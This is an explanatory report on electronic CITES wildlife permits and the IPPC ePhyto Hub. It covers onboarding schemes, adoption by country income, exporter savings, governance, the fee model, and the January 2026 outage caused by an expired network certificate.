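Direct links take more work to set up as membership grows, because each newcomer would have to test its system with every existing member. To avoid this, CITES's 2018 proposal *EPIX Onboarding* proposes that a sponsor, a country that already exchanges permits, test the newcomer's system on behalf of all the others (the "EPIX club").

A country new to the exchange first prepares with the CITES Secretariat, so that its early mistakes do not take up other countries' time. It plans its budget, compares its permit process with the standards and checks its XML files with an automatic tool. It then tests typical cases with its sponsor, a country already in the exchange. These cases include issuing a permit, asking for its status, cancelling it and correcting a quantity. The two countries record the results, and if the tests succeed, the new country joins the exchange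 and can sponsor others.

The scheme reduces the number of tests, but a newcomer still has to reach an agreement with each partner, and any partner can decline. These agreements are needed because CITES rules require a country that issues electronic permits to issue them on paper as well, unless it has specifically agreed otherwise with the other countries affected. CITES suggested that the agreements cover responsibilities, testing, how long to keep permits and how to share costs. They may also have to settle who is liable if goods arrive while the issuing authority's server is down.

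By 2019 China, the Czech Republic, Malaysia, Singapore, Sweden and Thailand had shown interest in exchanging permits. But a sponsor needs a working exchange of its own, and none was fully functioning, so the existing participants had little to offer newcomers.

### Why the export stamp is hard to replace

Direct exchange still needs a substitute for the wet stamp that records what actually left the country. Another agency, usually customs, adds this stamp after the Management Authority issues the permit. On paper, both agencies write on the same sheet. With an electronic permit, customs has to send its entry to the Management Authority's database, and the importing country has to be able to see it. A copy the importing country fetched before export would not include that entry.

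Many customs agencies also no longer look at every permit. They clear most shipments automatically and select some for inspection based on risk. CITES acknowledged in 2016 that stamping every export permit did not fit well with electronic clearance.

Importing countries also differ in how strictly they require the endorsement stamp. Of the seventeen parties in the Secretariat's study of permit control, two accepted foreign permits without an endorsement and at least one usually rejected them, according to CITES's *Electronic systems and information technologies, and authentication and control of permits* (2022). If an exporting country dropped the stamp, its traders could therefore have their permits rejected in some markets.

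The working group could not agree on a solution in 2021. A year later it accepted that an endorsement need not be physical, and the parties asked the Standing Committee, which oversees the treaty's work between conferences, to explore alternatives. CITES's *Electronic systems and information technology* (2023) records that by July 2023 some members of the group feared that too many kinds of endorsement would confuse border officers in importing countries.

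The Secretariat then studied how fifteen countries and the EU used two-dimensional barcodes on permits. CITES compared five things that such a code could contain:

| Content of the code | Security | Internet connection | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the permit | Low | Required | High |
| Link to a website that gives access to the permit | Low to medium | Required | Medium |
| Unencrypted permit data | Low | Not needed | Needs an app |
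| Encrypted data with a digital signature | High | Not needed | Needs an app |
| Verifiable credential, a signed statement in a newer standard format | High | Preferable | Needs an app |

The Secretariat recommended codes containing encrypted data with a digital signature, and suggested a website link for countries that were not ready for them. Encrypted codes work without a connection, which helps because officers cannot always get online at the border, but all countries would need the same app to read them.

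A signed code also shows only what the issuing authority knew when it created the code. A code printed with the permit cannot include a quantity that customs records at the port a week later. Customs would have to print a second signed code or update an online record, which the importing officer would need a connection to see. The study concluded that barcodes alone were not enough to authenticate or endorse a permit, and that officers needed reliable information both online and offline.

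### ASYCUDA eCITES

Before two countries can exchange permits, both need software to issue and process them. The Secretariat's *eCITES Implementation Framework* divides this work into four steps: issuing permits electronically, sharing them with the country's own customs, exchanging them with other countries, and producing annual reports automatically. A country can complete the first two steps without exchanging permits with other countries.

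The UN trade body UNCTAD offers a ready-made CITES software module as part of ASYCUDA, its programme for automating customs. The module handles permit applications, processing, issuance and reporting. UNCTAD adapts it to each country's language, laws and procedures, connects it to customs and trains the staff. In 2016 the CITES Secretariat estimated that this might cost USD 100,000 to 200,000 per country or subregion. The IPPC's GeNS, by contrast, is a single system that many states share.

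Sri Lanka launched its system in February 2020, and UNCTAD's *ASYCUDA Annual Report 2020* describes it as a cloud-based pilot. Mozambique followed, and by February 2025 these were still the only two countries where UNCTAD had installed the current version, although Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had paid for its upkeep and development.

By 2019 the Bahamas had officially asked for support, and Armenia, Botswana, Canada and Georgia had also shown interest. CITES reported at the time that the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of funding in developing countries. By late 2023 UNCTAD had assessed feasibility in the Bahamas, Cambodia and Vanuatu, and it later did so in Viet Nam.

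The software could still help spread direct exchange. In early 2025 the Secretariat was waiting for the results of a test exchange between Switzerland and the UNCTAD system, and wanted to use them to revise the EPIX guidelines. If UNCTAD builds a working exchange function into the standard product, each new user will get it with their permit system.

### Which countries exchange permits now

The evidence does not show that any two CITES countries routinely exchange electronic permits in place of paper. Switzerland and France are the best-documented pair, but in 2019 they had completed only the technical tests and were preparing to test how their officials would use the link. Switzerland had also recently begun exchanges with Norway.

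In 2020 two UN regional commissions set up a task force to help countries start pilots. Matthias Lörtscher, who had co-written the 2009 article on the Swiss–UK trial as head of the Swiss authority, chaired the task force, which met about once a month at first. *Electronic permit exchange (EPIX) of CITES permits* (Lörtscher, 2021) presented the task force's role and the Swiss experience to other governments. The task force stopped work after a meeting in May 2023 because the CITES working group was covering the same subject.

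In a UN survey that year, none of the 163 participating countries reported a full electronic CITES system, which would have included exchange with other countries. The Secretariat reported much the same in February 2025. The phrase "fully functioning" does not rule out partial exchanges, so Switzerland and Norway may still send each other some permits, but that would not be a system other countries could join.

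The CITES conference of December 2025 kept the existing approach when it adopted a set of decisions called *Electronic systems and information technology* (2025). Decision 20.127 invites, but does not require, countries to follow the EPIX and barcode guidelines, introduce electronic permits in phases and maintain reliable back-up systems. It also invites them to consider channelling CITES trade through particular ports and testing alternatives to the export stamp. It invites those using QR codes to tell the Secretariat which standards and security features they have chosen.

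CITES asked the Standing Committee in Decision 20.128 to keep developing standards and solutions for EPIX, monitor the tests of alternatives to the stamp, and report to the next conference. The committee must also consider how electronic systems can handle changes to a species' scientific name without losing the link to older trade data. Neither decision creates a hub or sets a date by which countries should exchange permits.

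### Why the IPPC got further

One possible reason is volume, since a country that issues many certificates gains more from automation. The two treaties are hard to compare on volume because figures for wildlife trade often count specimens, and one permit can cover thousands. Volume seems to matter for small traders, as CITES noted that an online system might cost some countries too much for the number of permits they issue. This can explain why those countries stayed out, but not why Switzerland and France were so slow.

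Money explains the choice of direct links better. The IPPC had a donor for its project, while CITES struggled to find one. The problem was who would pay, since a hub was not very expensive. The IPPC estimated that building one would cost USD 350,000, the same as two to four national ASYCUDA systems at the Secretariat's prices. A single direct link is much cheaper, so two countries that mainly want to trade with each other have little reason to build a hub for everyone. The IPPC's donor-funded project did not leave that choice to individual pairs of countries.

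The lack of a common certificate format is a weaker explanation. CITES has a standard permit form and had an XML format before the Swiss–French tests began. The IPPC's Hub works even though there is still no common format for additional declarations.

Under both CITES and the IPPC, a country can insist on paper until it agrees to accept electronic documents. But CITES permits also need the export endorsement and must not be used twice. The CITES working group tried to build these controls into the exchange, which requires two governments to coordinate their customs procedures and update each other's records. The IPPC's steering group chose only to deliver a copy of the certificate and left the rest to national authorities. CITES could have started the same way, by sending a copy ahead of the paper permit.

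The Swiss–French link suggests that these extra demands mattered a great deal. Both countries had electronic permit systems and a common data format, and could pay for the link themselves. They planned to have it running by the end of 2016, yet more than four years later the guidelines still listed open questions about the order of their messages.

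## Which states use electronic permits, and why poorer states lag

The ePhyto Hub has spread much further than the direct links between CITES states. In May 2026 it had 151 registered countries, more than 100 of which were exchanging certificates, according to IPPC's *Strengthening global digital phytosanitary certification* (2026). But many of these countries hardly use it. In the year to November 2025, the United States sent or received about 800,000 certificates through the Hub, while Zambia sent or received three.

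### Registered, connected and exchanging

A registered country has signed up to the Hub, but it may still be training staff or changing its laws. A connected country has linked either its own system or GeNS to the Hub, but it may be sending only test messages. An exchanging country sends or receives certificates for real consignments.

Published counts often mix up the first two groups. *Ex Post Evaluation of ePhyto Solution* (Pogorelsky, 2023), an independent evaluation for the project's main funder, describes the same 125 countries as "registered" in one place and "connected" in another. The table therefore puts both groups in one column.

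| Date | Registered or connected | Exchanging |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 92 | 50 |
| May 2023 | 125 | 75 |
| November 2025 | 148 | 98 |
| May 2026 | 151 | Over 100 |

The November 2025 figures come from an IPPC progress report (2026). The STDF (2026) reported 97 exchanging countries for the same month, so the counts are accurate to within a country or two.

A country does not have to exchange a minimum number of certificates to count as exchanging. The progress report names Angola among six countries that had begun to exchange actively over the previous year, but Angola made only two exchanges that year. A country's described status can also understate how much it exchanges. In October 2025 the IPPC described Guyana and the Bahamas as close to connecting to the Hub, yet by the end of November each had made around 4,000 exchanges in a year. They may have been receiving certificates through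 a web application while they prepared to connect their own systems.

Registrations partly follow training programmes. Eleven countries registered in the year to November 2025. Seven of them, including Botswana, Malawi and Zimbabwe, attended a July 2025 workshop that trained administrators from thirteen countries in and around southern Africa to run GeNS. By November, only Angola and Zambia from that group had exchanged any certificates, five in total. The workshop had taken place only four months earlier, so the others may need more time.

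### How many certificates the Hub carries

In March 2026 the IPPC reported that the monthly average had risen from 250,000 to 300,000 certificates. Three months later it reported "over 250,000" for May. The figures are compatible because the later one is only a lower limit and plant trade varies with the seasons.

Both are hard to reconcile with the country table in a funding paper by IPPC (2026), which lists how many exchanges each user made from December 2024 to November 2025. The entries add up to 4,704,588. The table counts each certificate twice, once for the sender and once for the receiver, so the Hub delivered about 2.35 million certificates, or 196,000 a month. Traffic would have had to grow by half within a few months to average 300,000 by March.

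Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. The table counts each successfully delivered certificate once, even if an agency sent it twice. The monthly figures may include repeat transmissions or replacements, but the IPPC does not define those figures in its announcements. The table is the better guide to who uses the Hub because it applies one rule to every country.

### Exchanges by income

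The funding paper also gives each country's income group, because expected contributions depend on it. It groups low-income countries with those on the UN's list of least developed countries. The table below shows each group's total exchanges and the median per country.

| Income group | Countries and territories | Exchanges | Share of total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income or least developed | 12 | 57,978 | 1.2% | About 200 |
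| Lower middle | 17 | 779,856 | 16.6% | 7,500 |
| Upper middle | 28 | 1,236,717 | 26.3% | About 18,000 |
| High | 46 | 2,630,037 | 55.9% | About 12,300 |

Uganda made 30,553 of the poorest group's exchanges, or 53%. Uganda, Senegal, Madagascar and Togo together made 96%. The other eight countries made 2,248 exchanges in total, and Nepal made none. Many other poor countries do not appear in the table.

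Above the poorest group, income explains less of the difference in how much countries use electronic permits. Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, made 228,423 electronic permit exchanges, more than France and Germany combined. Canada made 2,995, and Japan, which had only just started, made 9,465. The median number of exchanges is also higher for upper-middle-income countries than for rich ones.

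According to Pogorelsky, Kenya was developing electronic certificates with Dutch money and technical help before the Hub existed. The Netherlands is also one of the largest recipients of electronic certificates, so Kenya had a big partner ready to accept them. Canada reported in a survey of national plant protection organizations that it had issued no ePhytos between 2017 and 2023, possibly because it saw less need for them.

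That survey is from *Investing in trade digitalization* (Prykhodko, Ott and Koroleva, 2025), a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). Exchange counts can be low simply because a country exports few plants and needs few certificates of any kind, so it helps that the survey also includes ePhytos as a share of all phytosanitary certificates. In the 23 responding countries that issued ePhytos, that share rose from 2% in 2019 to 23% in 2023. This average excludes countries that did not use ePhyto, so the worldwide share was presumably lower.

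### China and Russia

China and Russia are missing from the table, though both exchange other certificates electronically. China has had an electronic certificate system since January 2010. *Connecting to the HUB* (Yang, 2018) reported that the system held more than 10 million certificates and that 57 countries used it. China was also one of the Hub's pilot countries, but it was still testing in September 2021, mainly because its system used a different version of the data format from other countries' and could not send certificates properly (IPPC, 2021). Pogorelsky found China still testing in 2023.

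China has gone paperless with individual partners. Since 20 April 2026, Chile has used fully electronic certificates for all its agricultural and forestry exports to China, after a pilot that began in August 2025. FreshFruitPortal's *China and Chile set up a fully digital phytosanitary certification system* (2026) does not mention whether the certificates are sent through the Hub. LexisNexis China reports that mainland customs authorities have stopped issuing paper certificates for plant and animal products bound for Macao and send the data over an official link instead. China may have started using the Hub after November 2025, but its known progress has been through bilateral arrangements.

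Russia had not registered with the Hub when Prykhodko and colleagues did their study. A lack of technology is unlikely to be the reason, because Russia's veterinary and plant health service already exchanges veterinary certificates directly with other governments. mts.kg's *Rosselkhoznadzor to Expand Digital Exchange of Veterinary Certificates with Kyrgyzstan in 2026* gives totals of more than 403,000 certificates received and 340,000 issued. The service also plans to expand these exchanges to Brazil and Morocco, which both use the Hub for plants.

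### Uganda, Samoa and the Cook Islands

Uganda shows that a poor country can introduce the system largely by itself. Before it adopted GeNS, its national system was unusable and officials issued certificates on paper. They often had trouble buying the blank forms, which delayed exporters. Ugandan officials learned about ePhyto on an IPPC-sponsored trip to the United States, then set up GeNS with remote advice from UNICC and the IPPC's regional coordinator. Donors supplied equipment but did not pay for the introduction of GeNS.

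Pogorelsky visited in January 2023 and interviewed officials and four exporters of flowers, coffee, fruit and vegetables. They preferred the new system to paper and found it quicker. Pogorelsky attributed much of the success to competent in-house IT staff, which many agencies lack.

Samoa, a pilot country, had much more help, including computers. By early 2023 its quarantine service issued nearly all its certificates in GeNS and sent them electronically to New Zealand, the United States and Fiji. But the service still had too few computers, especially at the airport. The internet connection at headquarters was unreliable, so inspectors often used their own phones and paid for the data themselves. Updates that slowed the Hub tended to fall within Samoan working hours, and UNICC's support staff usually took a day or more to solve a problem. Ugandan officials, whose time zone is close to Europe's,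 had praised the same support.

Most Samoan exporters are people sending food to family and friends abroad, perhaps only once. Training can reach the few regular exporters, but it makes little sense to teach everyone else to use an online application form. Some inspectors also distrusted the stored electronic signatures, and at least one had removed theirs and signed on paper instead. Even so, Samoa made 10,723 exchanges in the year to November 2025, more than three times as many as Canada.

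The IPPC presents the Cook Islands as proof that ePhyto saves money, citing more than 2,400 certificates exchanged in 2025 and France and the United States as new partners. Its funding table lists only 663 exchanges for the islands from December 2024 to November 2025. If both figures were counted the same way, the islands must have exchanged more than 1,700 certificates in December 2025 alone, which is unlikely for such a small country. As with the monthly totals, the publicised figure is the higher one. The figures show that the Cook Islands use the system but give little indication of how much.

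### What holds poorer countries back

An importing country's law has to recognise electronic permits before the country can do without paper. Pogorelsky lists legal status among the bigger obstacles worldwide, since some parliaments had to change the law first. Ukraine's plant quarantine law now lets inspectors issue paper originals only if the importing country demands them. UkrAgroConsult's *Ukraine to switch to electronic phytosanitary certificates for exports to the EU* reported that Ukraine would stop using paper certificates for exports to the EU on 1 November 2025. The EU's signature rules add a further step.

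The direct cost to a government is fairly low if it uses GeNS. Some countries had spent USD 8–10 million building their own systems. Sri Lanka, by contrast, reported spending about USD 32,000 on 17 workstations and USD 59,000 on a pilot project, and Costa Rica reported setup costs of about USD 30,000. A poorly funded NPPO may still struggle to find these amounts, and it must also pay for internet access and, later, replacement computers. Inspectors also work in fields and warehouses, where GeNS is of little use without a mobile connection. Samoan officials asked for a version that works offline, and in October 2025 the IPPC listed offline ePhytos among its possible improvements.

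Trained staff are hard to keep, and an agency that relies on one or two skilled people can lose the ability to run its system when they leave, even if the software is free. Before the Hub existed, Ethiopia tried an electronic certificate system with Dutch support, but trained staff left, there were too few technicians, and the server was in an unsuitable place. Ethiopia does not appear in the IPPC's table.

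Exporters in Uganda and Samoa could apply online but had to travel to an office to pay the fee, which cancelled out some of the time saved. GeNS could not take payments because every country has its own payment systems. In 2023 UNICC added a function that stores a PDF of the receipt, but this helps only people who can already pay online elsewhere. Officials and exporters in both countries said electronic payment was the improvement that would save them the most time and money.

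Donors have filled many of these gaps. The Global Alliance for Trade Facilitation, a partnership of governments and companies, had supported or was supporting twelve countries when it prepared its slides, *ePhyto Upscaling*. It reported adding electronic signatures in nine of them and electronic payment in four. The twelve included Senegal, Madagascar and Togo, which together with Uganda account for almost all exchanges by the poorest group. Pogorelsky concluded that without such help ePhyto would probably not have got very far in developing countries.

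But donor support does not guarantee use. The World Bank helped Côte d'Ivoire, Fiji and Nepal introduce ePhyto. In the year to November 2025, Côte d'Ivoire made 29,290 exchanges and Fiji 9,991, while Nepal made none. Nepal had reported issuing ePhytos in the earlier survey, so it may have stopped, or its certificates may not have met the table's counting rules.

The European Commission is also paying for training, equipment and a connection to TRACES in Cameroon, Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Sweden is funding the first ePhyto projects in Liberia and Sierra Leone. A group including UNICC has raised EUR 3 million for six African countries over three years, or about EUR 170,000 per country a year. That should be plenty for computers and training, but the countries will have to cover the running costs once the funding ends.

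Even a working electronic permit system may not be connected to customs. In Uganda and Samoa, the plant health agency's work remained largely separate from customs procedures. The IPPC has opened talks with UNCTAD about linking the Hub to ASYCUDA and has hired a consultant to find out why some Caribbean government systems do not work together.

### Why exporters still print certificates

All the exporters Pogorelsky interviewed still printed a copy and sent it with the goods, even when the electronic certificate had already arrived. In Uganda these copies were signed and stamped. Printing costs very little, and an officer who demands paper can hold up a container of fruit for days, so an exporter has good reason to print even if there is only a small chance that someone will ask. Exporters did save on couriers, because they no longer had to send the original ahead of the shipment.

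Some exporters need paper certificates even when the destination country does not require them. Banks may ask for one before they pay under a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the seller once it receives certain documents. Countries on the route may also want paper. Prykhodko and colleagues add that some firms do not know how ePhyto works. They also suspect resistance from people who earn money from the old system, such as the companies that print the forms.

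The Hub's statistics do not show whether a shipment with an electronic certificate also travelled with a paper one. Trinh Tan (2025), in *Move Goods, Not Paper*, surveyed 258 firms in ten countries for the Global Alliance to estimate how much carbon ePhyto saves. He warned that some border officers still require paper despite a digital connection. Exchange counts therefore overstate how far countries have given up paper. They also miss electronic certificates sent outside the Hub, for example through the regional system of South-East Asian countries.

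### What exporters save

Prykhodko and colleagues estimated how much exporters in Egypt, Serbia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan would save if electronic certificates (ePhyto) replaced paper ones. Because only Uzbekistan had adopted ePhyto at the time, they asked firms what paper certificates cost them and assumed that ePhyto would remove these costs.

The estimate adds up the cost of applying for and collecting certificates, the cost of replacing faulty ones, and the cost of goods waiting at a border for a document. The last two costs arise for only some shipments, so the study multiplied each by how often it occurred. For Ukrainian grain, collecting a certificate cost USD 3. About 2.36% of shipments needed a replacement, at an average cost of USD 2,672, which comes to USD 63 per shipment. The total saving is about USD 66 per shipment.

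| Exporters | Firms interviewed | Saving per certificate (USD) | Shipments that benefit with partners as of March 2024 | Yearly saving per firm if all countries joined (USD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, mainly fruit and vegetables | 12 | 83.5 | 38% | 208,751 |
| Ukraine, cereals | 7 | 66.3 | 56% | 10,161 |
| Ukraine, fruit | 8 | 18.1 | 42% | 2,204 |
| Serbia, fruit | 9 | 4.5 | 35% | 1,120 |
| Uzbekistan, fruit | 13 | 3.7 | 0% | 379 |

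The groups are small, and the results depend heavily on a few rare, expensive events that firms recalled from memory. In Egypt, delays affected an average of 3.85% of shipments and cost an average of USD 3,392 each. Multiplying these averages gives about USD 131 per shipment, but the study used USD 37. Firms with expensive delays tended to have fewer of them, so the study calculated each firm's expected cost first and then averaged the results. The method is reasonable, but with twelve firms, one more bad delay could change the figure considerably.

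The Global Alliance's figures are similar. It reported savings of USD 12 per certificate in Morocco from fewer trips to the NPPO's office, and projected savings of USD 4.30 in Thailand and USD 14–20 in Ecuador. It supported these projects, so it had an interest in good results. The overall range seems plausible, but for many exporters the saving is tiny compared with the cost of transport. Serbian fruit exporters, for example, paid USD 1,000–7,000 to ship a load and would save USD 4.50.

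An exporter benefits from ePhytos only if the importing country also accepts them. The study estimated that if Serbia and its neighbours joined together, only 35% of Serbia's fruit shipments would benefit. If the countries then testing or registered also began to exchange ePhytos, the share would rise to 39%, but adding Russia would bring it to 90%.

Uzbekistan also depends on the countries its trucks pass through. Its fruit travels to Europe through Kazakhstan and Russia, or through Turkmenistan, Iran and Türkiye. None of these countries used ePhyto at the time of the study, so drivers needed paper certificates even when the destination did not require them. The study estimated that Uzbekistan would lose about USD 146,000 over twenty years, which is the cost of setting up and running the system. If every country joined, Uzbekistan would instead gain about USD 1.1 million. Egypt would gain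 USD 27 million even with its existing partners, and USD 71 million if every country joined.

Kazakhstan has since joined the Hub and made 50,510 exchanges in the year to November 2025. Uzbek exporters who sell to Kazakhstan can now benefit, if officers there no longer ask for paper. Fruit sent on to Russia or Europe still has to cross at least one country that is not exchanging certificates through the Hub. Türkiye has registered but does not appear in the IPPC's table. Turkmenistan and Iran do not appear in it either.

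The same study used worldwide trade data to test whether ePhyto increases exports. It found that exports between two countries rise only once they exchange at least 57 ePhytos a year (30 for vegetables, 112 for cereals). Below the threshold, the estimated effect is negative. A few electronic certificates seem unlikely to reduce trade, so the exact threshold may partly reflect the curve the study fitted to the data. But if the benefits do come with volume, countries that export little have less reason to join early.

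### Electronic CITES permits

There is much less data on CITES permits, and it does not allow a comparison by income group. No country in the UN survey reported a full electronic CITES system, but a full system had to include exchange with other countries, so the survey does not show how many countries issue electronic permits domestically.

Sri Lanka and Mozambique were the only two countries that had UNCTAD's current CITES software by early 2025, and neither is rich. Sri Lanka, a GeNS pilot country, also made 55,629 exchanges through the ePhyto Hub in the year to November 2025. Mozambique does not appear in the Hub's table. It has had electronic wildlife permits for several years but did not send administrators to the GeNS training until July 2025. Which permits a poorer country digitises first may depend as much on which organisation offers help as on what the country trades.

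## Who runs and pays for the ePhyto Hub, and how it failed in January 2026

About 100 states exchange certificates through the ePhyto Hub, which UNICC operates. The states take the main decisions together in the Commission on Phytosanitary Measures (CPM), the IPPC's governing body. The IPPC Secretariat in Rome, the CPM's Bureau and a steering group of officials share the supervision.

### Who decides and who operates

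The CPM meets once a year, and all 185 parties to the treaty can take part. It sets the fees and approves major changes to the system. Its Bureau has one member from each of seven world regions and acts between sessions. The secretariat manages the programme from day to day and oversees UNICC. According to IPPC's *ePhyto Solution change management and enhancement proposals* (2026), central support answered about 500 requests in 2025. UNICC carried out 68 technical interventions that year, 22 of them to deal with incidents.

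The steering group also has a member from each of the seven regions, but only two of them, from the European Commission and the United States, appear on IPPC's attendance list for February 2026. The secretariat was then planning to revise the group's mandate. A month later the CPM decided to replace the group, after delegates had asked for clearer strategic direction and a leading role for national plant protection organizations, as IPPC (2026) reports.

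The replacement is the ePhyto Governing Body, whose rules are in IPPC's *Report of the CPM bureau virtual meeting, 28 and 29 April 2026* (2026). It will have seven to fifteen members: three to seven from national agencies, three to five other experts, one from the IPPC's committee on implementation, and up to two from the Bureau, if the Bureau chooses to add them. Together, the members must know how to certify plants, manage service agreements and manage the risks of global IT systems.

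The new body will meet online at least every two months and try to decide by consensus. If it can't agree, it refers the question to the Bureau and, if necessary, the CPM. Members pay their own costs and need good English, which could discourage candidates from poorer states. The secretariat may help some of them if it finds extra money. Nominations closed on 31 July 2026, and the IPPC expected the body to start work by the end of the year. The steering group carries on until then.

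### Who approves a change

In March 2026 the CPM also decided who may approve which technical changes. The governing body will take over the steering group's powers listed in this table.

| Type of change | What it covers | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Faults, security measures, settings that help countries connect | Steering group |
| Improvement | Moderate additions that do not disrupt the service or how countries use it | Steering group |
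| Development | New features or technology that countries must adapt to | CPM, after the steering group recommends it and the Bureau considers it |

The steering group can approve changes only within the ePhyto budget. The Bureau must approve maintenance or improvements that might exceed that budget, and the CPM decides on work that would exceed the total budget it has approved for the year. These limits leave the group with fairly small matters. In March 2026, according to IPPC records, it added "each" to the list of units, for goods that officers count one by one. The CPM approved the first phase of work on a common format for additional declarations, provided there is money for it.

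UNICC first installs a new release in a test version of the system, where countries can try it for at least two weeks. After UNICC corrects any faults the release introduced, the secretariat approves an announcement with the time of the update and any expected downtime. UNICC then installs the release in the live system. If something goes wrong, UNICC normally returns to the previous version. Emergency fixes go through a much shorter procedure, and UNICC may install them outside office hours.

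The secretariat's original proposal would also have approved all security measures in advance, so that UNICC could schedule them itself. The table the CPM adopted instead lists security measures under maintenance, which the steering group approves, so it is not entirely clear whether UNICC needs the group's approval for a routine security renewal that is not yet an emergency.

At the steering group's December 2025 meeting, shortly before the outage, the Bureau's representative asked how the new process would handle an incident that stopped the system from working normally. The secretariat replied that incidents followed a separate process, and the group agreed to mention that process in the new rules (IPPC, 2026).

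### What the system costs

The STDF paid for most of the construction, which cost about USD 1.7 million according to its evaluation report. The STDF's *An ePhyto Solution* puts its spending at USD 1,095,257 between December 2016 and April 2020. The system now needs USD 713,000 a year for maintenance, and the annual target including development is USD 1,263,000.

| Yearly cost | USD |
|---|---|
| Operating the Hub | 180,000 |
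| Operating GeNS | 283,000 |
| Programme management and support by the IPPC | 250,000 |
| **Maintenance in total** | **713,000** |
| Helping countries introduce the system | 250,000 |
| New features and modernisation | 300,000 |
| **Target with development** | **1,263,000** |

The Hub delivered about 2.35 million certificates in the year to November 2025, at an operating cost of roughly 8 US cents each. Maintaining the whole system costs about 30 cents per certificate. GeNS costs more than the Hub, presumably because it is a full application in which officers write, sign and store certificates. A state that builds its own national system has to pay for it itself.

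For years the system depended on a few donors who had made no long-term commitment. According to the independent evaluation for the STDF, the project had "largely deferred decisions on financial sustainability". In early 2024 the secretariat had money for that year but had secured none for the next, according to IPPC (2024). Some states wanted the FAO, which hosts the IPPC Secretariat, to pay some or all of the costs. The FAO was still looking for ways to do so when the CPM agreed on a fee model that spring.

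### How the fees work

The model combines a base fee, which depends on a country's income, with a usage fee, which depends on how many certificates the country sends and receives. The designers wanted two-thirds of the money to come from base fees, because much of the Hub's cost stays the same however many certificates pass through it. The table shows the sum of both fees in US dollars for 2027 and 2028.

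| Exchanges a year | Low income or least developed | Lower middle income | Upper middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 5,000–49,999 | 0 | 10,900 | 14,900 | 22,900 |
| 50,000–149,999 | 0 | 17,800 | 21,800 | 29,800 |
| 150,000 or more | 0 | 31,600 | 35,600 | 43,600 |

Kenya owes almost twice as much as Canada because it made far more exchanges. Canada made fewer than 3,000, so it owes the high-income base fee of USD 16,000 and no usage fee. Kenya's base fee is only USD 4,000, but it made more than 228,000 exchanges, so it also owes the highest usage fee, USD 27,600. Its total of USD 31,600 is slightly more than Germany's.

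Kenya pays 14 cents per exchange, and Canada pays more than USD 5. But the usage fee stops rising at 150,000 exchanges, which favours the largest users. The United States made three and a half times as many exchanges as Kenya but owes only 38% more in total, which works out to about 5 cents per exchange.

The fee can also rise steeply from one category to the next. Cameroon, a lower-middle-income country, made 4,620 exchanges and owes nothing, but with another 380 it would owe USD 10,900 a year. This gives Cameroon a reason to limit its exchanges, even though donors are helping it issue more electronic certificates.

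The poorest states pay nothing, however much they use the system. The 2024 proposal was less generous. It exempted them from the base fee, but Uganda would have paid a usage fee of USD 6,900, and Senegal, Madagascar and Togo would now owe the same amount under it. IPPC nevertheless described the fees for 2027 and 2028 as unchanged. Waiving the usage fee for these four states costs the system USD 27,600 a year, about 2% of the target. The terms for new users have become stricter. The secretariat now expects a contribution in their first calendar year of live exchange, whereas under the 2024 proposal they would have owed a base fee from the second.

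### Who has paid

By November 2025, about 22 of the 72 states asked to contribute had done so, and the money covered about half of the annual target. States are not legally bound to pay, and the model contains no penalty for those that don't. The secretariat reports to the CPM each year on which states have contributed. It has also warned that a shortfall would leave less money for development and for helping new members, unless other states made up the difference.

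The CPM thanked 22 states for contributing in 2025, and all except Mexico are high-income countries. Thirteen belong to the EU, and the European Commission pays part of its members' base fees. Chile, India, Italy, Kenya, Peru and Spain use the Hub heavily but were not on the list. Some governments find it hard to pay without a formal agreement or an invoice, so unwillingness may not be the only reason for their absence. The secretariat can send invoices on request, and the CPM noted a request to look for ways around the lack of a formal agreement.

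The secretariat told the CPM that the 2025 contributions were enough for maintenance, but half of the target is about USD 632,000, some USD 80,000 less than a year's maintenance. Earlier savings and advance payments covered the gap. The trust fund held about USD 1.3 million, enough for a little under two years of maintenance with no new income and no development. The secretariat wants a reserve for at least three years. There had also been a plan to set aside money for maintenance in advance (IPPC, 2026).

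The model could work if more states paid. The fees on the 2027 list add up to about USD 1.67 million from 85 states, roughly a third more than the target. The secretariat could lose a quarter of this and still pay for everything in the budget. If it received only half, it could pay for maintenance and about a fifth of the development work.

Several African and Central American states objected to the model in March 2026 and asked for a revision, arguing that the fees burden developing countries more, according to MAFF's *第20回 国際植物防疫条約（IPPC）総会（CPM-20）の結果概要* (2026), the Japanese agriculture ministry's summary of the meeting. They have a point about lower-middle-income states that use the system heavily, such as Kenya, but not about the poorest, which are exempt. Another suggestion was to charge less for receiving a certificate than for sending one. That would favour importing countries, but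 many developing countries use the system mainly to export.

The CPM kept the model because it had operated for only one year. The new governing body is to review it as a priority in 2027, so any change would probably come in 2028. Delegates also suggested that states that charge exporters for certificates could automatically transfer a small part of each fee to the trust fund. This would spare those states from finding the money in their annual budgets.

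IPPC (2026) reports that five states had pledged money to the ePhyto fund for 2026 by the March meeting. At the exchange rates in that paper, the pledges total about USD 267,000, or a fifth of the annual target. Argentina, which did not contribute in 2025, pledged exactly its fee of USD 21,800. Canada pledged CAD 150,000, nearly seven times its fee, so the fund still depends partly on countries giving more than their fees. In May the secretariat was preparing individual letters to ask countries for money. In June IPPC still called predictable funding "a key challenge".

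### The outage of January 2026

UNICC has to renew the public network certificate of the Hub and GeNS before it expires. According to the IPPC secretariat's *Examen des incidents récents dans le cadre d’ePhyto* (2026), the certificate expired in early January 2026 because a change freeze planned by UNICC's partners had delayed the update. During a change freeze, nobody may make significant changes to a system. Many IT departments impose one over the year-end holidays, when few staff are available to repair mistakes.

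Some GeNS users then lost access for about 33 hours. This was a serious failure for them because they use GeNS to write certificates as well as send them. A state with its own system can keep issuing certificates while the Hub is unavailable and send them later, but a state that relies on GeNS has to go back to paper forms, which it may no longer have.

UNICC's first repair restored access for most GeNS users but left the configuration incomplete, which caused new problems in some countries that exchange phytosanitary certificates through the Hub. UNICC corrected the remaining faults on its side soon afterwards. A few countries still had trouble for several weeks, because their national systems were set up differently and some needed their own corrections. One likely cause is that some systems were set to trust only the old security certificate, so they would have rejected the new one until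 local technicians changed the setting.

IPPC's programme update for March 2026 describes a disruption "following a technical update" and leaves out that the certificate had expired. According to the fuller report, however, the disruption started because UNICC had not made an update, and an incomplete repair then prolonged it.

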